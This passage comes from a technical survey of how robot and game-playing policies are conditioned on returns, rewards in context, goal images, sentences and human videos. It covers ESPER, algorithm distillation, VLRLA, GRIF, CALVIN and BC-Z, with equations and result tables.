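For option A and a return of 10, this is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. The policy has learned which action was taken when the return was 10, without accounting for the times the same action led to a lower return. More data doesn't change this. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, Paster and colleagues increased the training data twentyfold, to 5 million frames, and the return-conditioned agent did not improve.

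Expert action inference has the same problem. The model would predict returns of 0, 5 and 10 with probabilities 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05. With κ at 10 and a return range of 0 to 10, the shift raises the probability of sampling a return of 10 from 0.05 to about 0.94, and the agent's average return is about 1.25.

In this example a better-informed user could ask for 5. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a case where no request makes the policy reliably choose the good action. The good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1, but the recorded players chose the good action only 10% of the time. The good action with a return of 1 makes up 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of the recordings, and the bad action with a return of 1 makes up 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A policy asked for a return of 1 therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, although always choosing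 the good action would average 0.9. Asking for 0, the only other return in the data, gives a lower average.

They also prove when return conditioning does work. For an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1,

return requested − average return achieved ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

Here ε is the largest probability that a step turns out differently from usual, and α is the share of recordings that achieved the requested return, taken from the starting situation where that share is smallest. The requested return also has to drop by each reward the agent receives. If nothing in the environment is random after the start, ε is 0 and the agent achieves the requested return on average. With ε at 0.001, α at 0.1 and ten steps, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. For options A and B, with payouts scaled so that the maximum is 1, the bound is 2.2, which guarantees nothing because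 the shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway.

Atari games are close to deterministic, as Paster and colleagues point out, so the results on 41 games reveal little about this weakness. When they tested the model, Lee and colleagues also turned off "sticky actions", an option that makes the game repeat the previous button press at random.

Even without randomness, return conditioning can't reliably combine the good parts of different recordings. In some recordings, the agent might go from a door to a corridor and then take a wrong turn, while in others it starts in the corridor and reaches the goal. No recording that starts at the door has a high return, so asking for a high return there doesn't match any recording. Methods that estimate the value of each situation separately can combine the route to the corridor with the route from there to the goal.

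### Repairs and their conditions

Paster and colleagues propose ESPER, a method that sorts the recordings into clusters of similar behaviour and labels each recording with its cluster's average return instead of its own. If all plays of A are in one cluster and all plays of B in another, the labels are 1 and 5, and a request for the highest label selects B.

The clusters must not contain information about luck, because a cluster of "plays of A that won" would bring the problem back. ESPER therefore trains a second network to predict what the environment will do next, and penalises any clustering that improves those predictions. Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, an agent can reliably meet a target if and only if knowing that a recording met the target does not improve predictions of the environment.

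In the ESPER paper's own gambling game, where the best action always gives a reward of 1, ESPER averaged 1.0, while a return-conditioned agent averaged −0.02. In the game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 and the return-conditioned agent scored 0.57. ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its adversarial training, in which two networks work against each other, is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

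Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER protects only against luck in what the agent observes next. If the payout from option A did not show up in the next observation, ESPER could still separate winners from losers. They add that ESPER gives the same label to two quite different behaviours with the same average return, so the policy blends them.

Their alternative replaces the return input with a learned code z, which a network uses to summarise the rest of each recording. z must carry no information about future rewards or observations that the history and the current action don't already reveal. The policy learns to act given z, and another network learns the average return for each z. At test time, the software samples many codes and uses the one with the highest predicted return. Yang and colleagues prove that the agent achieves the predicted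 return on average if the recordings reflect the real environment's probabilities, this constraint on z holds exactly and training finds the best possible networks. In practice, training only approximates the last two conditions. The method found the best choice in a betting task modelled on the case where no request works, but it still can't join parts of different recordings.

Another option is to replace return conditioning with a value-based method, which averages over good and bad luck. One such method, conservative Q-learning, also scored 1.0 in the gambling game. But Lee and colleagues found that in the multi-game setting it did not improve with model size, and its larger versions did much worse on new games. Return conditioning is popular partly because it keeps behaviour cloning's simple training method, which scales well.

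### Working out the task from rewards

An agent can also use reward as evidence after it has acted. It tries something, sees the reward, and adjusts its idea of the task without any change to its weights. Vintix, described in the previous section, uses this method, called in-context reinforcement learning.

The training method behind it, algorithm distillation, comes from Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. Like the Google team, they trained a transformer on the histories of programs learning by trial and error. The main difference is that their context is longer. Four frames of Atari are too few to show a player improving, so the Multi-Game Decision Transformer can only learn what good and bad play look like. When the context spans several episodes, the model has to predict how the learner's behaviour changes after successes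 and failures, so it learns to improve in the same way.

Laskin and colleagues chose tasks that the agent cannot identify from its observations. In Dark Room, the agent moves on a 9 by 9 grid and observes only its own position. It gets a reward of 1 when it is on an invisible goal square, and each episode lasts 20 steps. In a harder version, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which makes 6,561 possible tasks. After training on fewer than 2,000 of these, the model needed two to four episodes of context to perform almost optimally on tasks that were mostly new to it.

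A comparison model, trained only on expert episodes much as Gato was, mostly failed to explore. When both models received a recording of mediocre play as a prompt, the comparison model stayed at about that level, while the distilled model improved until it was close to optimal.

These histories also reduce the risk of self-delusion. The learner in the recordings did not know the task in advance, so its early actions are weaker evidence about the task than an expert's would be. The model can learn to rely on the rewards instead.

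### VLRLA: a robot that adjusts between attempts

In October 2026, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLRLA*, applied this method to robots that also take written instructions. They start from π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and keep all its weights frozen. Between the part of π0.5 that processes images and text and the part that generates movements, they insert a small trainable transformer with a memory. At each decision it receives the robot's joint state, the previous chunk of actions, the latest reward, a marker for the end of an episode, and its memory of earlier attempts. It outputs a correction Δz to the internal representation z that π0.5 passes to its movement generator:

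z′ = z + Δz

Before training, Δz is zero, so the robot starts out behaving exactly like π0.5.

The training histories have to show behaviour improving. In simulation, Shi and colleagues recorded π0.5 while reinforcement learning improved it. For a real robot arm, they recorded the robot working alone, then with an operator controlling the first third of each episode, then two thirds, and finally all of it. In the data for a fruit-placing task, the success rate rose from 35% in the first stage to 93% in the last. Each training sequence joins one episode from every stage, in order.

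Shi and colleagues compared four methods on 12 simulated tasks, six of which were in the training histories, with 128 trials per task. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that updates the model's weights. RoboTTT also adapts from its history but receives no rewards, and they wrote their own version of it because its code was not public.

| Method | Six seen tasks | Six unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
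| π0.5 | 48.6% | 53.3% |
| RoboTTT | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| GRPO | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| VLRLA | 66.2% | 60.6% |

VLRLA improved on π0.5 in every task. Its lead over GRPO on seen tasks comes from one task, handing over a microphone, where VLRLA succeeded in 78.9% of trials and GRPO in 32.8%. On the other five, VLRLA averaged 63.6% and GRPO 64.5%. On unseen tasks, the rewards put VLRLA only 2 points ahead of RoboTTT, which could be chance.

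Shi and colleagues ran further simulations with a simpler version of the model to test whether it was using its history. Success stayed near zero when they erased the memory, and rose once and then levelled off when they kept supplying only the first episode's history. A saved history also helped in new attempts at the same task with different starting positions, raising initial success from about 55% to 70% on one task and from about 65% to 85% on another. A saved history can therefore work like a demonstration prompt that the robot has recorded for itself.

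On the real robot, π0.5 put the fruit in the right container in 21 of 45 runs. VLRLA did so in 19 on its first attempt, when it had no history, and in 22, 27 and 28 on the next three. The trend is encouraging, but 45 runs are too few to be sure that VLRLA's final lead of seven over π0.5 is real.

In all these tests, the instruction already identified the task, and the rewards mainly helped the robot carry it out. In another experiment, the instruction was ambiguous. The robot was told to "put the power adapter into the plate", but there was a green plate and a yellow plate on the table. Only one earned a reward, and the robot wasn't told which. A target return of 1 would be useless here, for the same reason as with the blocks. But the robot could find the right plate after one attempt, because if it put the adapter in the green plate and got a reward of 0, the right plate had to be the yellow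 one. An ideal agent would succeed half the time on the first attempt and every time after that.

Shi and colleagues built the training data from 185 successful demonstrations, about half for each plate, and replaced the colour-specific instructions with the ambiguous one. They then used hindsight relabelling to create pairs of histories that begin with the same placement, say in the green plate. In one history, that placement earns a reward of 1 and the later episodes also use green. In the other, it earns 0 and the later episodes switch to yellow. Only the reward differs at the start, so the model has to use the reward to predict what comes next. Over 44 runs on the real robot, success rose quickly after the first episode.

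The robot also gets a reward of 0 if it drops the adapter, which gives no information about the right colour. All the demonstrations ended with the adapter in a plate, so the model could not learn to tell a wrong choice from a failed attempt at the right one. Someone also has to judge each attempt and reset the table before the next, whereas adding the word "green" to the instruction would have specified the colour before the robot moved.

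## Robot play data: goal images with a few written instructions

Unlike return conditioning, training with goal images doesn't require rewards, because every recording already contains pictures of states the robot reached. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) used such pictures as goals to train a simulated robot arm on hours of recordings made without a set task. They added a small number of written instructions so a user could direct the arm with a sentence instead of a picture.

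### Turning play into training examples

Lynch and Sermanet use "play" to mean recordings in which an operator does whatever comes to mind with a robot arm. The arm is at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, three buttons and a block. Each recording is a stream of observations and actions, without task labels or marks showing where one activity ends and the next begins.

Hindsight relabelling turns the stream into examples:

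1. Choose a shortest and a longest window length, w_low and w_high.
2. For every length w in that range, cut out every run of w consecutive steps.
3. Take the last frame of each window as its goal image, s_g.
4. Store the window as a demonstration of how to reach s_g from the window's first frame.

The policy is π(a | s, s_g), where s is the current observation. It learns by behaviour cloning, with the loss

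L(θ) = −E₍τ, s_g₎∼D [ Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t, s_g) ]

where τ is a window and D is the set of all windows with their goals.

Suppose the operator reaches for the drawer handle and pulls. One window may end with the hand on the handle and another with the drawer half open. Each is a correct demonstration of how to reach its own last frame, whatever the operator intended. The labels are less reliable when the outcome depends partly on luck, a weakness that return conditioning shares. If a dropped block bounces into the drawer, relabelling treats the drop as a way of putting blocks in drawers.

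A stream of T steps contains T − w + 1 windows of length w, which is about T when the stream is long. Using every length from w_low to w_high therefore gives about T × (w_high − w_low + 1) examples. Lynch and Sermanet had about seven hours of play at 30 steps a second, or about 756,000 steps, and used windows of 16 to 32 steps. The formula gives 12.9 million examples, somewhat more than the roughly 10 million they report.

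These examples overlap heavily. Each action appears in 408 windows (16 + 17 + … + 32), but those windows end in only 32 different frames. Relabelling gives each action many goals but adds no new movements to the seven hours. The goals are also only about a second away, so a user has to break a longer job into short steps.

An operator can often get from the first frame of a window to the last in several ways. To keep the policy from averaging them, Lynch and Sermanet trained a second network to compress each window into a code for the route the operator took, and the policy receives this code as an extra input. A third network learns to predict likely codes from the starting observation and the goal alone, and supplies the code at test time.

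### Why sentences need an annotator

The last frame of a window can serve as a goal because it is the same kind of data as the robot's observations. Written instructions are a different kind of data and don't appear in the recording, so a person has to watch the window and decide how to describe it.

Lynch and Sermanet showed annotators a looping clip of one or two seconds, along with its first and last frames, and asked, "How do I go from start to finish?" The annotators described 10,000 clips, about 0.1% of the total. Their answers included "open the drawer", "slightly close your hand" and "do nothing". The researchers asked for only the main actions. They thought "open the drawer" was more useful than a description of where the fingers go, because a user is more likely to give that instruction.

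By 2026, researchers were using models to write some of the instructions. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a vision-language model to describe what a robot did in videos of its failed attempts. The description replaces the original instruction, so a failed attempt at one task becomes an example of another. Because the robot was following the original instruction when it acted, the training method has to correct for the mismatch.

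### One policy for both signals

With 10 million windows labelled by picture and 10,000 labelled by sentence, Lynch and Sermanet trained a single policy on both. They call the method multicontext imitation learning. One encoder, f_image, turns a goal image into a vector z of 32 numbers, and another, f_text, turns a sentence into a vector of the same size. The policy π(a | s, z) receives only the vector. The loss is the average of two behaviour cloning losses:

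L(θ) = ½ L_image(θ) + ½ L_text(θ)

L_image(θ) = −E₍τ, s_g₎ [ Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t, f_image(s_g)) ]

L_text(θ) = −E₍τ, ℓ₎ [ Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t, f_text(ℓ)) ]

Here ℓ is the annotator's sentence. The policy learns most of its movements from the goal images, and it learns from the sentences which movements go with which words. Because the two losses have equal weight, each window with a sentence counts about a thousand times as much as each window without one.

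The instruction "open the drawer" and a picture of the open drawer tend to produce similar vectors only because the same policy has to produce similar actions from both. Nothing in this loss requires the vectors to be similar.

### Play against purpose-made demonstrations

Lynch and Sermanet tested policies on 18 tasks, alone and in 925 chains of four. Annotators wrote the test instructions the same way as the training ones, and about three quarters also occurred in the training data. For comparison, the researchers trained a policy on 100 purpose-made demonstrations of each task, each with a written instruction. The demonstrations totaled about an hour and a half, so they also trained a policy on play data cut to the same length.

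| Training data | Signal at test time | Single tasks | Chains of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-made demonstrations, 1.5 hours | Sentence | 20.0% | 7.1% |
| Play, 1.5 hours | Sentence | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| Play, 7 hours, no sentences | Goal image | 66.4% | 53.0% |
| Play, 7 hours | Sentence | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| Play, 7 hours, with a pretrained sentence encoder | Sentence | 74.1% | 61.8% |

The policy did as well with sentences as with goal images, although annotators had described only one in a thousand windows of play. Training on play also gave better results than training on demonstrations of the tested tasks. One reason is that play includes the movements between tasks and recoveries from awkward positions, which reduces the problem of covariate shift. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the play policy appears to have had up to 10,000 written instructions, while the demonstration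 policy had 1,800.

When the researchers replaced the camera image with the exact positions of all objects, the policy reached 88.0% with 1.5 hours of play and 88.5% with seven hours. The extra hours had therefore mainly helped it interpret images.

The pretrained sentence encoder made the most difference with unfamiliar wording. On about 15,000 instructions that used synonyms missing from the training data, it raised success from 37.6% to 60.2%. It also let the policy follow instructions in 16 other languages 56.0% of the time. The 18 tasks stayed the same, so these results show generalisation only to new wording.

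### CALVIN: several blocks and longer chains

The 2020 desk had one block, so the policy never had to work out which block a sentence meant. Mees, Hermann and colleagues (2022) built a harder public benchmark, *CALVIN*, with three blocks of different colours, 34 tasks, chains of five instructions, and four versions of the desk with different textures and layouts. It includes 24 hours of play, or about 2.4 million steps. With windows of 16 to 32 steps, the formula gives 40.8 million examples, in line with the 40 million they report. They labelled 1% of the data with instructions, and the test instructions use wording that is not in the training set.

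Multicontext imitation did poorly. When trained and tested on the same desk, it completed 53.9% of single tasks but only 0.08% of the chains. It completed the first task of a chain 48.9% of the time, and when it did, it completed the second about a quarter of the time. It sometimes handled a block correctly but chose the wrong one, because the sentence encoder gave instructions with "red" and "blue" very similar vectors.

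The arm's starting position had also been a clue to the task. If a recording begins with the hand next to the drawer, the task probably involves the drawer. CALVIN removes this clue by starting each chain with the arm in a neutral position.

Later the same year, Mees, Hermann and Burgard (2022), in *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, introduced a model called HULC that raised the average number of tasks completed in a chain from 0.41 to 2.64. Most of the gain had little to do with language. When they reran the 2020 method with movements expressed relative to the gripper instead of as positions in the room, and with randomly shifted training images, it averaged 1.82. HULC also adds a loss that pulls the vector for a sentence towards the vector for the matching video and away from the vectors for other videos in the batch. Without this loss,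 HULC averaged 2.29.

HULC completed all five tasks in 28.3% of chains when it had trained on the desk used in the test. When it had trained only on the other three desks, it completed 1.1% of chains and averaged 0.67 tasks per chain. Much of what it learned from the relabelled data was specific to the training desks and did not carry over to a new layout.

### GRIF: matching a sentence to a change

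*Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) also aligns sentences with pictures, but its method, GRIF, matches each sentence to a pair of images, one from the start of the recording and one from the end.

A robot might move a towel to the middle of a table from the right in one recording and from the left in another. The final images are identical, but the instructions are "move the towel to the left" and "move the towel to the right". An encoder that receives only the final image has to give both recordings the same vector, so the vector can't be used to tell which instruction belongs to which recording. An encoder that also receives the starting image can represent the direction of movement.

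GRIF scores how well a sentence ℓ fits a start image s₀ and goal image g by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way:

C(s₀, g, ℓ) = cos( h(s₀, g), f(ℓ) )

The encoders h and f then learn to pick the right pair of images for each sentence out of a batch:

L = −log [ exp(C⁺/λ) / ( exp(C⁺/λ) + Σ_i exp(C_i⁻/λ) ) ]

C⁺ is the score of the correct pair, the C_i⁻ are the scores of pairs from other recordings, and λ controls how strongly differences in score count. A second term trains the encoder to match each pair of images to the right sentence. If the batch contains both towel recordings, an encoder without the start image must score them equally. The fraction then can't exceed 1/2, so the loss for that sentence can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69.

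The choice of wrong answers also matters. In *Goal representations for instruction following*, He and Myers (2023) explain that when wrong answers were chosen at random, the encoders learned to recognise the scene and ignored the task. If only one recording in the batch contains a towel, the word "towel" is enough to find it. He and Myers therefore drew up to half of the wrong answers from the same scene as the right answer.

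Both encoders start from CLIP, a model already trained to match images with captions from the web. CLIP accepts one image, so Myers and colleagues duplicated the weights of its first layer so it could accept two, and halved them to keep the output at its usual size. After the alignment training, they froze the encoders and trained the policy on 7,000 recordings with instructions and 47,000 without.

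They tested GRIF on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, with 15 instructions in three scenes. Averaged over the instructions, GRIF succeeded 81% of the time. Their version of Lynch and Sermanet's joint training succeeded 30% of the time, and an adaptation of BC-Z, which the next section covers, succeeded 45% of the time. A policy trained by plain behaviour cloning on only the recordings with instructions never succeeded.

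In one of the scenes, Myers and colleagues removed parts of GRIF one at a time. These are the averages over its eight tasks:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full GRIF | 74% |
| Without the 47,000 recordings that have no instruction | 48% |
| Without the start image | 41% |
| Without the alignment loss | 41% |
| Without CLIP's earlier training | 8% |

The paper says the version without the start image fails almost completely, but the paper's results for that version average 41% across the individual tasks. The start image clearly helps, though CLIP's knowledge of words and objects made a larger difference. The recordings without instructions mainly improved how the robot handled objects, and the version without those recordings still often went for the right object.

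GRIF also needs more annotation than the 2020 method, since 13% of its recordings have instructions. Its encoders get worse at matching instructions to recordings when they are trained on fewer instructions. Given a new instruction and 256 recordings, they ranked the right recording in their top five 86% of the time after training on 7,000 instructions, 73% after 3,000 and 52% after 1,000.

### Details that the picture fixes

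*RT-Sketch* measured how much irrelevant details in a goal image affect a robot. It compared similar policies that took a sentence, a goal image or a hand-drawn sketch, each trained on about 80,000 demonstrations. On ordinary tasks, the goal-image policy readjusted objects excessively to match the picture. It did this in 7% to 40% of its runs, depending on the task, and sometimes undid its work or knocked things off the table. The sentence policy did it in at most 6% of runs.

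The researchers then placed five to nine extra objects on the counter. The goal-image policy retried excessively in 10 of 15 runs (67%), compared with 2 of 15 (13%) for the sketch policy. The goal-image policy often picked up the wrong object, put it down and started again. The researchers had prepared the goal images before adding the objects, so matching them exactly would have meant clearing the extra objects away. The sketches also left out these objects, but their blank background did not suggest an empty counter.

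The opposite can also happen when an important detail is only a small part of the picture. When asked to stand a can upright, the goal-image and sketch policies tended to put it in the right place but leave it lying down. The sentence policy stood the can up, since the word "upright" specifies that detail, but placed it less precisely.

### Order, manner and hidden results

A goal image is a poor way to specify a task that barely changes how the scene looks. Coffee looks much the same before and after someone stirs it, so a policy that does nothing already matches the image. A goal image also can't convey "do not touch the cup", because the cup can end up in the same place whether the arm avoids it or pushes it and puts it back. Play data makes this worse, because the operators touched whatever they liked. A series of goal images can show the order of steps, but not how fast or how gently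 to move.

Adding the start image does not help here, since both images look the same whether or not the robot stirs. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that GRIF is unsuited to instructions about how to do something, such as "pour the water slowly". Lynch and Sermanet's annotators wrote sentences such as "slowly move the door to the left", so their policy could in principle learn what "slowly" means, but their tests did not measure whether it did.

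CALVIN's scores don't measure how the robot performs a task either, because the benchmark judges success by comparing the first and last states. To pass the task of pushing a block left, the robot has to move the block more than 10 centimetres left, and the block has to be resting on a surface at the start and end, so a robot that picked it up and carried it would also pass.

A goal image can be ambiguous even when only the result of the task matters. *FoAM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot putting an object on one of several shelves in a locker. If the camera can't see inside, the final image is the same for every shelf. In another scene, "pick the right yellow block" and "transfer the right yellow block" both end with the block out of view.

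FoAM takes both a sentence and a goal image. During training, it also predicts the features of the camera image that will follow its actions, and a "foresight" loss penalises differences between this prediction and the goal image. Liu and colleagues tested it on 86 simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each training task. Four of the tasks were new and required picking up blocks in colours that were not in the training data.

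| Policy | Block tasks | Locker tasks | New colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only (MT-ACT) | 71% | 32% | 0% |
| Goal image only | 39% | 23% | 45% |
| Both, without the foresight loss | 81% | 51% | 11% |
| Both, with the foresight loss (FoAM) | 91% | 85% | 66% |

The goal image alone did worst on the block tasks, where different instructions can end in the same image. On new colours it did much better than the sentence alone, because the policy could compare the image with the scene without knowing the word "purple". Adding a sentence to the goal image reduced success on new colours from 45% to 11%, presumably because the policy had learned to rely on sentences and the new ones were unfamiliar. Adding the foresight loss more than offset this drop.

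Success rates were lower on a real robot. FoAM put a vegetable on the right locker shelf in 14 of 20 attempts, compared with 10 for the sentence-only policy. With an unfamiliar fruit, FoAM succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the sentence-only policy in none.

### Producing the picture first

He and Myers point out that photographing the finished task for a goal image usually means doing the task first. This is easy in research, because the simulator or an experimenter can arrange the scene. But someone who wants a robot to clear a table would usually have to clear it themselves first, which defeats the purpose of using the robot.

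Image generators offer a way around this. Liu and colleagues trained one on about 20,000 pairs of first and last frames, each labelled with the name of the task. Given a photograph of the current scene and an instruction, it generates an image of the intended result in about four seconds. They then trained and tested one policy with generated goal images and another with real ones. Out of 40 attempts to put fruit and vegetables in a bowl, the policy with generated images succeeded 20 times and the one with real images 16 times. The difference could be chance, but the generated images were evidently good enough to use as goals. They were less reliable for a rack of test tubes, sometimes showing the tube in the hole next to the one requested.

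*SAGE* (2025) reports that image generators often fail to produce good goal images for unseen tasks. Instead, it describes the scene as a graph of objects and their relations, plans changes to the graph, and edits the photograph to match each intermediate step.

Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, studied what makes a generated goal image useful. Their system, SGE-Goal, marks where the relevant objects are, predicts where they should end up, and then draws the image. They compared it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and other generators on CALVIN, using GR-MG, an existing policy that takes a sentence and a goal image. For chains of tasks, each generated image was the starting point for the next.

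| Signal given to GR-MG | One task | Three in a row | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 59.0% | 13.1% | 0.2% |
| Sentence and image from Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3% | 18.1% | 4.4% |
| Sentence and image from SGE-Goal | 73.1% | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| Sentence and real final image | 73.6% | not tested | not tested |

For a single task, SGE-Goal's pictures were practically as good as real ones. In longer chains of tasks, small unwanted changes to the background accumulated in Gemini's pictures. Across nine generators, success depended mainly on whether the picture showed the right object in the right place (rank correlations of about 0.9) and hardly at all on how realistic it looked. Sentences alone may have given poor results partly because the policy used, GR-MG, was designed to receive an image as well.

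SGE-Goal did not outperform Gemini in a second simulator that more closely resembles real scenes. Gemini's pictures led to 12 successes in 96 attempts there, and pictures from the best version of SGE-Goal led to 10. Both systems also add a delay. SGE-Goal takes about 10.6 seconds per picture, so it can draw a goal for each step of a job but can't redraw it continuously as the scene changes.

A generated picture also contains no more information about the user's wishes than the sentence did. If someone asks for "the cup on the shelf" and there are two shelves, the generator has to choose one, and the policy then treats that choice as the goal. The generator adds knowledge of what the finished task should look like, in a form that a policy trained by relabelling can use.

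VLAs can already follow written instructions, and researchers have added goal images to those instructions. *GIFT* (2026) fine-tunes an existing VLA, CogACT, with generated goal images, and reaches about 88% success on a simulated grasping task. When the researchers removed the instruction and kept the image, success on grasping and stacking fell to zero. That drop could have come from the training rather than from unclear images, because fine-tuning also became unstable without the instructions CogACT had been trained with. π0.7, another robot model from 2026, also combines instructions with goal images, and generates new images while it works.

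## BC-Z: the same robot told by sentence and by human video

A video of a person doing a task shows the movements and the order of the steps, which a goal image leaves out. But unlike Gato's prompts, it contains no robot actions, and a human hand doesn't look or move like a robot's gripper. In *BC-Z* (2022), Jang, Irpan and colleagues at Google trained the same design of robot policy to take either a human video or a sentence, and it did far better with sentences. Since late 2025, several robot models have done better with human videos than with sentences on unfamiliar tasks.

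### Two encoders and a control layer

BC-Z splits the policy into an encoder and a control layer. The encoder, q(z | w), turns the user's command w into a task embedding z, a vector of 512 numbers. The control layer, π(a | s, z), takes z and the camera image s and outputs the next movement of the arm and gripper ten times a second. The embedding strengthens or weakens the features that the control layer detects in the image. If z comes from "pick up the grapes", it can strengthen the features that respond to grapes.

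For sentences, Jang and colleagues used a pretrained multilingual sentence encoder and left its weights unchanged. For videos, they trained their own encoder, which takes 20 frames arranged in a grid as if they were one picture. Its loss has two parts:

L = −log π(a | s, z_h) + D_cos(z_h, z_ℓ)

Here z_h is the embedding of a human video, z_ℓ is the embedding of the sentence for the same task, and s and a come from a robot recording of that task. The first term is the behaviour cloning loss. The second term is 1 minus the cosine similarity, D_cos(z_h, z_ℓ) = 1 − z_h · z_ℓ. Minimising it pulls the video's embedding towards the sentence's.

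Before the researchers added the second part, the video embeddings fell into two clusters, one for each set of objects in the data. The encoder had learned which objects were on the table rather than what the person was doing with them. The control layer similarly predicted actions from coincidences in the camera image unless the researchers added random noise to the task embeddings during training.

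### A hundred tasks, recorded twice

Seven operators steered 12 robots through 100 tasks, using a virtual reality headset and hand controllers. They recorded 25,877 episodes, or 125 hours of robot time. A single sentence described each task, such as "place the bottle in the ceramic bowl". Twenty-one of the tasks, which cover many skills, used one set of objects. The other 79, mostly placing and wiping, used a second set.

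In 14,769 of the episodes, the latest version of the policy controlled the robot, and the operator took over when it was about to fail. These corrections show the policy how to recover from its own mistakes, which reduces covariate shift. A policy trained only on episodes that the operator steered throughout succeeded 23% of the time on eight tasks. Replacing half of those episodes with corrected ones raised the success rate to 47%.

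The researchers also collected 18,726 videos of people doing the same tasks by hand in homes and offices. This took much less time because a person can do a task five to seven times faster by hand than by steering a robot. Several webcams filmed each attempt, and each view counted as a separate video.

### The results

| Tasks | Signal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 21 trained tasks | One-hot number | 42% |
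| 21 trained tasks | Sentence | 40% |
| 21 trained tasks | Human video | 24% |
| 28 held-out tasks | Sentence | 32% |
| 28 held-out tasks | Human video | 4% |

The encoder was not trained on any of the test videos, even when it had been trained on the task. For each held-out task, the policy received either the average embedding of ten videos or one sentence.

Four of the held-out tasks used only objects from the larger family of 79 tasks. The other 24 mixed objects from the two families. In one, for example, the robot had to put a banana from one set into a ceramic bowl from the other. The sentence policy averaged 48% success on the first four tasks and 29% on the mixed ones, while the video policy averaged 19% and 2%. The video policy's near-total failure on unfamiliar mixtures of objects suggests that the second part of the loss had reduced the encoder's dependence on the visible objects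 without removing it.

### Encoder or control layer?

Jang and colleagues used the trained tasks to find out which part of the policy limited its success, the task embedding or the control layer. A one-hot number identifies the task exactly, so 42% is the control layer's success rate when the task is certain. The sentence policy did almost as well. On held-out tasks, it usually moved towards the right objects, and most failures came in the last centimetre, when the gripper didn't close, didn't let go or narrowly missed. The researchers concluded that the control layer limited the sentence policy more than the embedding did. The video policy succeeded only 24% of the time even on trained tasks, so they concluded that inferring the task from a video is much harder.

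The near tie with one-hot numbers doesn't show that a *new* sentence gets a useful vector. Each trained task had only one sentence, so the control layer kept receiving the same 100 vectors, apart from the noise, and any 100 clearly different vectors might have worked as well. The robot's movements towards the right objects are better evidence that new sentences get useful vectors, though Jang and colleagues describe these movements without counting them.

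The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The policy moved its arm in a circle in 69% of attempts when given a one-hot number, 12% when given the sentence and none when given a video. It placed a pepper on a sponge in 83% of attempts with the sentence and 36% with the number. Some of these figures come from very few attempts. The video policy's best result, 83% for picking up a cup, has a standard deviation of 15 points, which corresponds to about six attempts.

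A separate test measured the video encoder without the robot. The encoder in this test had been trained only to match videos to sentences, without behaviour cloning. For 84% of new videos of trained tasks, the embedding was closer to the right sentence than to any of the other 99. If the policy had succeeded in 40% of those cases and never in the others, its success rate would have been about 34%. Mistaking one task for another therefore probably explains only part of the drop to 24%.

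### Two signals or two encoders?

The sentence encoder had already learned from a large amount of text, while the video encoder learned only from BC-Z's own recordings of 100 tasks. The gap between 32% and 4% therefore does not show that sentences specify tasks better than videos do.

Jang and colleagues tried a video encoder pretrained on instructional videos. It averaged 9.3% success on seven held-out tasks, compared with 14.4% for their own encoder. Its vectors were very similar from task to task, perhaps because it grouped videos by background instead of by action. So pretraining alone was not enough to close the gap, but this video encoder and the sentence encoder were not equally matched.

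BC-Z's loss also restricts what a video can convey. Training pulls the video's embedding towards that of a short sentence, so the embedding is penalized for encoding anything else the video shows, such as the path of the hand. The test tasks couldn't reveal an advantage of video either, because a verb and one or two nouns were enough to describe each one.

### DeL-TaCo: a sentence and a demonstration together

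Yu and Mooney object to BC-Z's loss on similar grounds, arguing that a policy gains little from receiving both a demonstration and its sentence if training makes their embeddings nearly identical. Their own policy, DeL-TaCo, receives both, so they used a contrastive loss like GRIF's, which lets a demonstration's embedding keep information that its sentence lacks.

The demonstrations are recordings of a simulated robot arm rather than human videos, and the encoder receives only the first and last frames. In each scene, the arm has to put one of three objects into one of two containers. The instruction identifies the object by name, colour or shape, and the container as red, green, front, back, left or right. Combining 50 object descriptions with six container descriptions gives 300 tasks.

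Suppose the demonstration shows the arm putting a cup into a red container at the front left. If the containers have since moved, the robot can't tell whether the user means the red one, the front one or the left one. The sentence identifies the right container. If the sentence describes the object in words that never occurred in training, the demonstration shows which kind of object the user means.

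Yu and Mooney trained on 198 tasks, with 200 demonstrations of each, and tested on the other 102. They also ran an easier version in which all the objects were familiar and only some of the colour and shape descriptions were new. They trained another policy directly on the test tasks to estimate the best achievable score.

| Signal | New objects, colours and shapes | New colours and shapes only |
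|---|---|---|
| One-hot number | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Sentence | 17.1% | 25.4% |
| Demonstration | 20.8% | 20.0% |
| Sentence and demonstration | 25.8% | 31.6% |
| One-hot number, trained on the test tasks | 69.3% | 61.7% |

The combination did best on new tasks in both versions, but its scores are still low. A policy that handled every object perfectly but chose at random would succeed 16.7% of the time. Replacing the contrastive loss with BC-Z's loss cut DeL-TaCo's score on new objects from 25.8% to 12.5%.

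In another test, the scene contained two identical objects and the sentence didn't specify which one to pick up, while the demonstration left the container ambiguous. The policy scored 18.4% with the sentence, 27.5% with the demonstration and 30.5% with both. The last two scores differ by less than their standard deviations, so this test provides little evidence that the policy combined the two clues.

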